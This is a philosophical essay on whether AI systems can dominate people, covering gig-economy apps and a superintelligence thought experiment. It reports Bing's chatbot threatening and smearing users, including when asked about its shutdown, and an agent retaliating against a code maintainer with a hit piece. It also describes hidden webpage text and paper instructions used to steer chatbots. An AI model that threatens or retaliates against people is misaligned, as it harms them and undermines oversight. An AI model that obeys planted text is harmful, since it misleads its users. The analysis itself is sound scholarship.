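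Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that personalising arguments made a model more persuasive by much less than training or instructing it to persuade. A persuasive argument is therefore poor evidence that the model has inferred anything about the person it is addressing. People may also not know that a model is tailoring its arguments to them. *The Dangers of A.I. Flattery* (2025), an episode of the technology podcast Hard Fork, discusses a secret experiment on Reddit users in which researchers from Zurich posted AI-written arguments, some tailored to details that a model had inferred from a user's past posts.

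In all these cases the researchers had told the models to win the argument, and the models used what they knew about people to do it.

### Bing and its critics

In February 2023 Microsoft let a limited number of people try a version of its Bing search engine that included a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, got the chatbot to reveal its internal codename, Sydney, and what appeared to be the rules its makers had given it. He posted them on Twitter. Five days later he asked the chatbot what it knew about him.

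Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023) reports that Microsoft's Bing chatbot correctly listed public facts about a user, called him talented and curious, and then described him as a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality". The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* quotes the chatbot as saying "security and privacy" instead, so he may have received a similar reply more than once. Fox Business' *Microsoft AI chatbot threatens to expose personal info* reports a version of the exchange in which the chatbot threatened his reputation. The chatbot also told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, then deleted the messages.

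Matt O'Brien, a reporter for the Associated Press, had a similar experience. *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, the agency's account carried by NBC DFW, reports that the chatbot complained about earlier news coverage of its mistakes and threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods. It also compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s. WFAE (2023), a radio station that broadcast an interview with O'Brien, reports that the chatbot became hostile only after he asked whether Microsoft should shut it down.

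Microsoft's explanation in *The new Bing & Edge* was that chats of 15 or more questions can confuse the model, and that it sometimes reflects the user's tone. This may account for some of the cases, but the Associated Press found that the chatbot became defensive after a handful of questions. The user's tone also doesn't explain von Hagen's case well, since he had asked for an honest opinion and got a warning.

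The chatbot's instructions may partly explain why it called von Hagen a threat to its confidentiality. According to Time, it said that its codename was confidential and that it wasn't allowed to reveal it. Von Hagen had got it to reveal the name and made it public, and the chatbot probably found his posts by searching the web. A model instructed to keep a secret could call the man who exposed it a threat after reading about him, without any lasting resentment. Its training text probably contributed too, because science fiction has many stories about computers that face being switched off, and the computers usually resist.

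The chatbot was hostile in separate conversations, usually about its rules, its mistakes or its future. That pattern suggests that the hostility wasn't just random, though people are also much more likely to share a threat than an ordinary reply. The hostility didn't amount to a lasting grudge. When the Associated Press asked Microsoft for comment, the chatbot itself replied that it didn't recall the conversation and that such a comparison with Hitler sounded very unlikely.

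The chatbot also had few means of carrying out its threats, so they hardly count as interference. Von Hagen told Time that he didn't feel at risk from Bing, because its abilities were limited, but that he worried about later systems.

### Kevin Roose's reputation

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, spent two hours talking with the same chatbot on Valentine's Day 2023. It repeatedly told him it loved him and, as Roose recalls in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, tried to break up his marriage. His article about the conversation spread widely, and many other outlets covered it.

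For months after Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing, readers sent him screenshots of other chatbots being oddly hostile when his name came up. Longreads quotes his later account of a user asking a version of Meta's Llama 3 how it felt about him. Llama 3 had no connection with Bing and came out more than a year after that conversation, but it produced a rant of several paragraphs that ended "I hate Kevin Roose."

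Roose thought that these systems had learned to associate his name with the downfall of a prominent chatbot, and so saw him as a threat. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared his situation to Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a powerful AI that keeps track of its enemies and punishes them forever. The web developer Baldur Bjarnason rejects the comparison because he thinks the model merely produced the most common response on the internet to Roose's name.

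Bjarnason is right that the rant doesn't show that anything was keeping track of Roose, but his explanation is too simple. Most people who wrote articles about Roose and Sydney didn't say they hated him. The model had probably learned a story in which a chatbot had reason to dislike Roose, and a question about its feelings prompted it to play that chatbot. A user who asked it for a list of New York Times columnists might have seen no hostility.

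Roose then tried to improve his reputation with chatbots, as he described in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024). Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told him that "chatbots are highly suggestible" and that a model can memorise text from the internet. Among other things, Roose added flattering text about himself to his website in a colour that human visitors couldn't see, and chatbots that read the site began to describe him more warmly.

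Roose's trick resembles the hidden instructions that some scientists put in their papers for AI reviewers. He only had to change the text the chatbots read. He didn't have to convince them that he was sorry or would write kinder columns, as a courtier out of favour would have had to convince a king. A lasting disposition to punish critics would have been harder to change. But the learned association could still harm a critic, because people ask chatbots about job applicants and authors. A reporter who knows this might hesitate to write something that could make them the villain of a popular story about AI.

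### The agent and the maintainer

The chatbots that insulted O'Brien and Roose could only write to whoever was talking to them. The AI agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 had its own blog and its own account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model use tools and work continuously with little supervision.

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, submitted a change to speed up some of matplotlib's code. Shambaugh closed the submission on 11 February because matplotlib doesn't accept code from AI agents acting alone. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) finds that, of the projects it compared, only matplotlib explicitly banned agent accounts and set out consequences.

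According to its own log, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent next looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and found that he had made the same kind of improvement himself. The project had accepted his, which produced a 25 per cent speedup, while the agent's had produced 36 per cent. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of hypocrisy and linked to it from the closed submission. Under "What I Learned", the agent wrote "Research is weaponizable". It also planned to monitor whether Shambaugh responded or doubled down.

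No other case here comes as close to full strategic responsiveness. The agent researched Shambaugh, chose a response to fit what it found, and planned to watch his reaction. But it misread him. In the log, it attributed his decision to ego and a fear of AI, but Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had set the task aside so that beginners could learn from it, and had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to do it himself. An attack can hurt someone even if it gets their motives wrong, and Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

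The agent's anonymous operator later said that they had set it up as a social experiment and usually sent only replies of five to ten words. They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read the post before it went up. After the criticism began, they told the agent to act more professionally. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI.

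Shambaugh has better evidence against a human posing as the agent than against the operator telling the agent to attack. He and others used GitHub's records to show that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, which makes a human impostor unlikely. But the operator could have sent it an instruction at any point, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that it is trivial to prompt such an agent to do this kind of thing. However, the agent soon published an apology and attacked nobody else, which Shambaugh thinks doesn't fit a troll looking for attention.

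Even if nobody ordered the attack, the agent's instructions encouraged a confrontational tone. Each time an OpenClaw agent starts, it reads a file that describes its personality. Rathbun's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to let humans or AI intimidate it, to push back when necessary and to call things out, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator says they don't know when the line "Don't stand down" appeared. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since getting a model to behave badly usually takes much more elaborate prompting.

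The operator also switched the agent between models from several companies, so its combativeness may have come more from the file than from any one model. If so, that trait was as stable as the file. One attack is not enough to show that the agent would have attacked the next maintainer too, and the post could also be due in large part to the many angry blog posts about open-source disputes that models have learned from.

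Anyone with a copy of the file could narrow down the cause by running the agent many times, rejecting its code each time, and removing one line of the file at a time. If the attacks stopped without "Don't stand down", that line probably caused them, whether the operator or the agent had added it. If they continued with OpenClaw's default file, the models had probably learned to respond this way before anyone gave them a personality.

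## When people fear an AI system's reactions, does the system dominate them or its owner?

Delivery riders who take their orders from an app often worry about how it will react if they turn one down. With current apps, the power they fear belongs mainly to the company. An AI agent with enough discretion could also dominate riders itself, much as a manager can dominate staff in a firm someone else owns.

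Resilience's *Gigification* (2025) quotes Shaf Hussain, a London food courier who enjoys having no "human boss" but says that the delivery companies still control couriers. The difficulty is that couriers rarely deal with anyone who gives them orders, yet somebody seems to be in charge of them.

### The company behind the app

In *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, Muldoon and Raekstad (2022) examine firms such as Uber and Deliveroo. They call domination algorithmic when an algorithm directly determines how the dominating power operates. "Directly" means that the algorithm's instructions reach workers without a person having to interpret them or decide anything. They think the dominators are the owners and managers, who act together as a group agent. The powers, they write, "do not inhere in the algorithms in isolation".

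Bosses have always had most of these powers. They control what workers know, which jobs workers do and how that work is judged, and software lets them do this more often and in finer detail than human supervisors could. In one study that Muldoon and Raekstad cite, the Uber app showed drivers a passenger's average rating but not the destination, so they couldn't tell whether a trip was worth taking. Pay for a job can change by the minute and differ between workers, so a worker who dislikes an offer has to guess whether refusing it will affect later ones. Drivers whose average customer rating fell below 4.7 feared losing their jobs, and some workers have lost their accounts without warning or any right to contest the decision.

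Muldoon and Raekstad point to co-operatives to show that the technology itself isn't the dominator. CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery co-operatives, has its own software that matches orders to couriers and estimates delivery times. Its members own the business, so they can decide together what the software should aim for. The example is persuasive, but CoopCycle differs from Deliveroo in its software as well as its ownership, because a co-operative has no need for fluctuating pay or automatic punishments. Muldoon and Raekstad also accept that a co-operative's managers could come to dominate members who don't use their democratic rights.

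Most scholars of gig work give a similar answer, according to van Doorn (2024) in *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy*. They think gig companies have too much power and use algorithms to control workers at scale.

Elon Musk's control of the social media company Twitter is an example of power that visibly belongs to one person. *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination* (Hoeksema, 2025) begins with his purchase of the company in October 2022. Musk fired the board and about half of the staff, reinstated many banned accounts, and briefly banned several journalists. In December, he asked users whether he should step down as head of the company and promised to abide by the result. Of more than 17 million votes, 57.5 per cent were in favour, and he gave up the post the following May.

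The vote counted only because Musk had chosen to hold it and honour it, and the company remained Musk's property afterwards. So in Pettit's terms the users had latitude, even if they seemed to control Musk on that occasion. Hoeksema's point doesn't depend on whether Musk's decisions were good, since a platform's owner can impose a particular will on it either way.

The economist Yanis Varoufakis also attributes the power to owners. *Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas, 2025) summarises his argument that online platforms have replaced capitalism with "technofeudalism", in which Uber's drivers serve the platforms with their work and Facebook's users serve them with their data. If the comparison is apt, the software is more like the lord's bailiff than the lord. But peasants could have good reason to fear a bailiff too, so the comparison doesn't quite settle whether the system or its owner dominates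 people.

### Do Maas's answers conflict?

Maas's dissertation divides people into the "shapers" of an AI system, who develop and deploy it and hold the power, and the "affected", who use it or live with its results. The abstract of Maas's *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (2025), a short conference paper, instead describes domination "between the AI and the person subjected to the AI".

The conflict is mostly one of wording. In the paper, Maas describes a power relation between people and AI systems "including their developers and deployers". In a longer version in the dissertation, Maas calls talk of technology dominating anyone a "short-hand", because nobody can separate a system's output from the people who build and use it. Maas says there that innovators dominate as long as nobody regulates what they release, and notes that an open letter calling for a pause in AI development was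 addressed to AI labs.

This is harder to reconcile with one footnote in the dissertation, on which an algorithmic system, unlike a tree or a mountain, can count as an agent because it changes state depending on whom it interacts with. An agent could be a dominator in its own right, which would make the short-hand literally true. But this standard for agency is very low. A ticket barrier meets it, since it changes state depending on whether a person has a valid ticket, yet unlike Pettit's bottle robot it doesn't pursue a goal through changing circumstances. An agent can also take part in domination without being a dominator, like the guard forced at gunpoint to watch a prisoner. Maas can therefore call a system an agent and still hold that its makers do the dominating.

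### When the makers can't foresee what a system will do

The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks that some AI systems already have power of their own. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he says that when we talk of an algorithm's power, we usually mean the power of those who design or deploy it. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, could change Facebook's News Feed and thereby affect what billions of people saw. But Lazar thinks an AI system itself exercises power when its decisions materially affect people's prospects, options or attitudes in ways that its makers and deployers can't foresee and control.

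Lazar's example is the training of language models to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by having a model compare pairs of answers against a list of written principles, which the company calls a constitution. The first version drew on sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Its principles overlapped, sometimes conflicted, and were not ranked by importance, so the model did much of the interpreting. Lazar concludes that when such a model refuses a request, both the company and the model are exercising power over the user.

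In a footnote to the same essay, Lazar says that social relations between people and bots can so far be reduced to relations between people. This is in tension with the claim that the model itself exercises power over its users. He could reconcile the two by saying that a model can make its own decisions without yet being a party to a social relation, but he would then need to explain what else such a relation requires.

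A system doesn't have power over people just because its owner can't foresee its decisions. If a company closed riders' accounts by lottery, it couldn't foresee who would lose theirs, but the lottery would have no power over anybody. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) gives a better test. Roughly, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, A is able to do otherwise, and no other agent effectively controls A. The second condition would rule out the lottery, as long as being able to do otherwise requires more than the possibility of drawing a different name.

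Power in Lazar's sense isn't enough for domination. He understands liberty as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it, and he rejects the republican ideal because it can't be fully achieved. A republican who accepted his account of chatbots would still have to ask whether users can check or direct what the chatbots do to them.

### Whose change of attitude would matter?

To help find out who holds the power over a delivery rider, we can ask who could change what happens to her by changing their attitude towards her, without having to persuade anyone else.

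An attitude here is a settled readiness to treat a person or group better or worse, with or without feeling. Gaius, the Roman who owns forty slaves he has never noticed, passes the test because he would sell them all if he turned against them. So the test doesn't assume that a dominator can tell what people think or feel. The words about persuasion exclude people who merely have influence, such as an investor who dislikes the rider but would have to persuade the owners to dismiss her.

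If we used this test alone, we would count too many people as dominators. Any passer-by who took a dislike to the rider could push her off her bicycle. But the law forbids it and she can call the police, so we should also ask whether she has some way to check or direct how she is treated.

Suppose her app offers her orders, sets the fee for each, and flags her account for closure if her last hundred customer ratings average below 4.7. A support worker reviews flagged accounts and can keep them open. The table also includes a case in which the company has handed these decisions to an AI agent.

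| Whose attitude changes | What could happen to the rider | Can she check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The owners | New rules and fees for all riders, or the loss of her account | Barely, beyond what the law requires |
| The support worker | A flagged account is closed instead of saved | Only if the company hears appeals |
| A customer | A bad rating, which matters most near the cut-off | Rarely |
| A fixed formula | Nothing, since it has no attitude to change | The question doesn't arise |
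| An AI agent with discretion | Worse orders, lower fees or a closed account | Only if the company hears appeals |

A single customer's rating can put a rider below the cut-off. If her hundred ratings average 4.72, they add up to 472. If a customer who would have given her five stars gives her one instead, the total falls to 468 and her average to 4.68. Muldoon and Raekstad count customers among those with uncontrolled power over workers. A customer who has no idea that a rating can lead to someone losing her account wouldn't meet Pettit's requirement that dominators know of their power, though many customers probably have some idea.

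If the software applies a fixed formula, the rider has good reason to fear that her account will be closed, but no reason to fear displeasing the software. Her fear is about a rule that the owners chose and can change. The freelancers who spoke of pacifying an algorithm were in much the same position if the software they worried about applied fixed rules.

Someone may object that competition sets riders' fees, so an owner who warmed to them and doubled their pay would soon lose the business to rivals. *Up Close and Personal* discusses critics who argue on these grounds that bosses have too little choice to count as dominators, and that the real dominator is capital as a whole. Muldoon and Raekstad report a related worry that competition would force co-operatives to copy the firms they hoped to replace. The objection is strongest for pay but weak for individual accounts, because an owner could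 reopen one rider's account tomorrow without losing ground to competitors.

### An agent with discretion

Suppose the company replaces the formula with an AI agent. It tells the agent to keep deliveries fast and costs low, and gives it a memory and control over orders, fees and accounts. The rider complains about a long wait at a restaurant. Nobody at the company has heard of her, but the agent stores a note that she is difficult. From then on, it offers her the worst orders and doubts her explanations when she is late.

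By the test, the agent has power over her, since she would be better off if it came to regard her as reliable. It could also meet Pettit's awareness requirement if it represents what its tools allow it to do to riders. The AI agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh suggests that an agent could act against someone without an order, though someone may have ordered that attack.

A stored note seems more like an attitude than a rating does. A rating of 4.68 also changes how the rider is treated, but it would be strange to say that the formula dislikes her. The rating has one consequence, which the company fixed in advance, while the note can affect any decision the agent makes about her, including ones that nobody at the company thought of. This difference is one of degree, and some systems fall in between. Software that learns the lowest fee each rider will accept adapts to her closely, but only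 to pay her less. It seems more natural to attribute this to the owners, who want cheap deliveries and have found an efficient way to get them.

Owners keep their power when they delegate it. *Up Close and Personal* describes workplaces in which owners decide what to produce, the year's targets and the business's location, while managers decide how fast people work, how they dress and what they do from minute to minute. The paper argues that workers there may have two dominators. A manager who gets on badly with a worker may give her the worst shifts even if the owner wishes her well. The owner may also close the plant and end her job, however much her manager likes her.

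The owner's ability to sack the manager doesn't free the worker from the manager's power. For Pettit, the person subject to a power must control it, and the worker doesn't control it just because somebody else could. Lazar's third condition has to be read with this in mind. If an owner "effectively controls" a manager simply by being able to sack them, then hardly any manager has power over staff, which is plainly false. The condition makes better sense if it means that the owner settles the particular decisions.

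Much therefore depends on how the company uses its AI agent. If a person at the company decides every case and the agent only carries out the decisions, the agent is like the guard at gunpoint, and only the company dominates the rider. If the agent recommends closing accounts and a person approves each recommendation without reading it, the agent is effectively a manager. Both the agent and the company dominate the rider, and she has a reason to be careful around the agent that she wouldn't have around the formula.

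Muldoon and Raekstad would resist this conclusion. They say that even if such systems came to need almost no human intervention, it would still be best to see the domination as a relation between people, because the bosses choose to install the system and continue to sustain it. This is a good reason to blame the bosses and hold them to account, but it doesn't show that they are the only dominators. If a king appoints a governor for life, the people of the province live at the governor's mercy, even though the king may be responsible for everything the governor does.

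The bosses who keep a system running have more control than the king has, because they can switch it off. But if a company would lose its whole business by switching off its dispatch agent, it can only end all of the agent's decisions by accepting that loss. It may still have no practical way to notice or correct the one decision that hurt this rider.

There may also be nobody left to switch a system off. Muldoon and Raekstad borrow Blunt's case of a legislator who sets up an oppressive regime run by automata and soon dies. They count this as algorithmic domination, while leaving open whether only agents can dominate. The test gives a different result. If the automata just apply the legislator's rules, nobody's change of attitude can make a difference now, so nobody dominates the people living under them. This seems hard on those people, who are as stuck as they were the day before the legislator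 died. But people who live beside a minefield are also stuck after the army that laid it has gone home, and they have a complaint against the army but no one to placate. If the automata could revise the rules and decide whom to spare, they would dominate the people living under them.

### Would people pander to a friendly superintelligence?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow considers a machine that no owner can control. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if we are lucky, the computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many people who worry about superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses humans at almost everything, hope to make it friendly. Sparrow argues that a friendly superintelligence would still dominate us, because it could interfere in our lives whenever it wanted and we couldn't stop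 it.

Sparrow considers several reasons a superintelligence might not dominate us. It might interfere only for our good, but a benevolent dictator could do the same and still dominate us. It might consult us first and act only on our wishes. Sparrow replies that a government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if they can ultimately overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Its designers might also guarantee that it never wanted to harm us. Sparrow thinks this isn't enough if the machine could still harm us should it want to. Our freedom would be safe only if its design made such a want impossible, and he doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, or that a machine with them would be a genuine agent. Fixed motives would also be dangerous if the machine's idea of our interests differed from ours.

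Sparrow then predicts that people would have "a strong incentive to pander to it". Humanity might work to please the machine so that it didn't turn against us, just as dogs and cats work to please us so that we will feed them. He compares this to how many women and employees have to anticipate what a powerful person wants and avoid annoying them. People would also find it hard to plan while worrying about how their superiors would respond.

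Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to Sparrow by applying the same argument to God. On Luck's account, Sparrow argues that we should want to be free, so we shouldn't want anything to dominate us. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us, so we shouldn't want one to exist. Luck then considers an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God, whose goodness is no more of a check than the machine's friendliness. God might listen to our wishes, but we couldn't overthrow God, and we could hardly look God in the eye as equals. If Sparrow is right, we shouldn't want God to exist either.

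Luck also uses God to question Sparrow's doubts about hardwired limits. A perfectly good being can't want to do evil, yet few people conclude that God isn't an agent. Most of us couldn't really want to torture a child for fun, either. So it seems a being can be an agent even if it can't want certain things, and a machine that couldn't want to harm us might be an agent too. This is Luck's strongest point against Sparrow, though it doesn't help anyone build such a machine.

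The wider analogy is a problem only for people who want God to exist, whether or not they believe that God does. A consistent republican could accept the conclusion and be glad to live in a universe without a master. Others might say that God's company would be worth the loss of freedom. Luck then considers whether losing this kind of freedom has to be bad. That is a different objection, because someone could raise it while accepting that the machine would dominate us.

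### What if the machine attends to nobody in particular?

The pets in Sparrow's analogy have owners who notice them, so a dog that begs at the table gets fed because somebody sees it and softens. Similarly, pandering to a superintelligence would make sense only if it had wants that our behaviour could change, and if it treated those who pleased it better than those who didn't. Sparrow doesn't argue for these assumptions separately. He imagines cameras everywhere, which would let the machine see us, but it could see us without caring whether we are grateful.

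A machine that read people perfectly would give them no reason to pander insincerely, just as no one can flatter an all-knowing God, who knows whether they mean it. People might still try to become sincere. The incentive that Sparrow describes is strongest when a machine tracks people's attitudes closely but can still be misled.

Suppose instead that the machine responds only to humanity as a whole, and that if everybody pandered to it, the chance of its turning against us in a given year would fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. With eight billion people, one person's pandering would lower that chance by about one in 800 billion. Even if she put her own loss at a million units, pandering would be worth only about a millionth of a unit to her, so she wouldn't bother for her own sake. But someone who cared about everyone else as much as herself would have a good reason to pander and to make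 her neighbours do it too. People might then watch one another's manners towards the machine, as Havel's greengrocer and his neighbours watched one another's windows, even if the machine noticed none of them individually.

Trying to please an AI system would be pointless if it paid no attention to people at all. Sparrow mentions Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose job is to make paperclips and which uses people as raw material. People might hide from it or try to sabotage it, but praising it would not save them. They would be more like mice in a field that a farmer is about to plough than like pets.

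Sparrow's claim about domination can survive this change because it rests on the machine's power over us and the possibility of its wants turning against us. A machine that knew what it could do, and whose aims could change, would pass the change-of-attitude test, as Gaius does, even if it never distinguished one person from another. But Sparrow would lose the incentive to pander, which he calls a sure sign of domination, and much of the appeal of his comparison with pets. If the machine had no aims that could change, his claim about domination would fail too, and the machine would be closer to the minefield.
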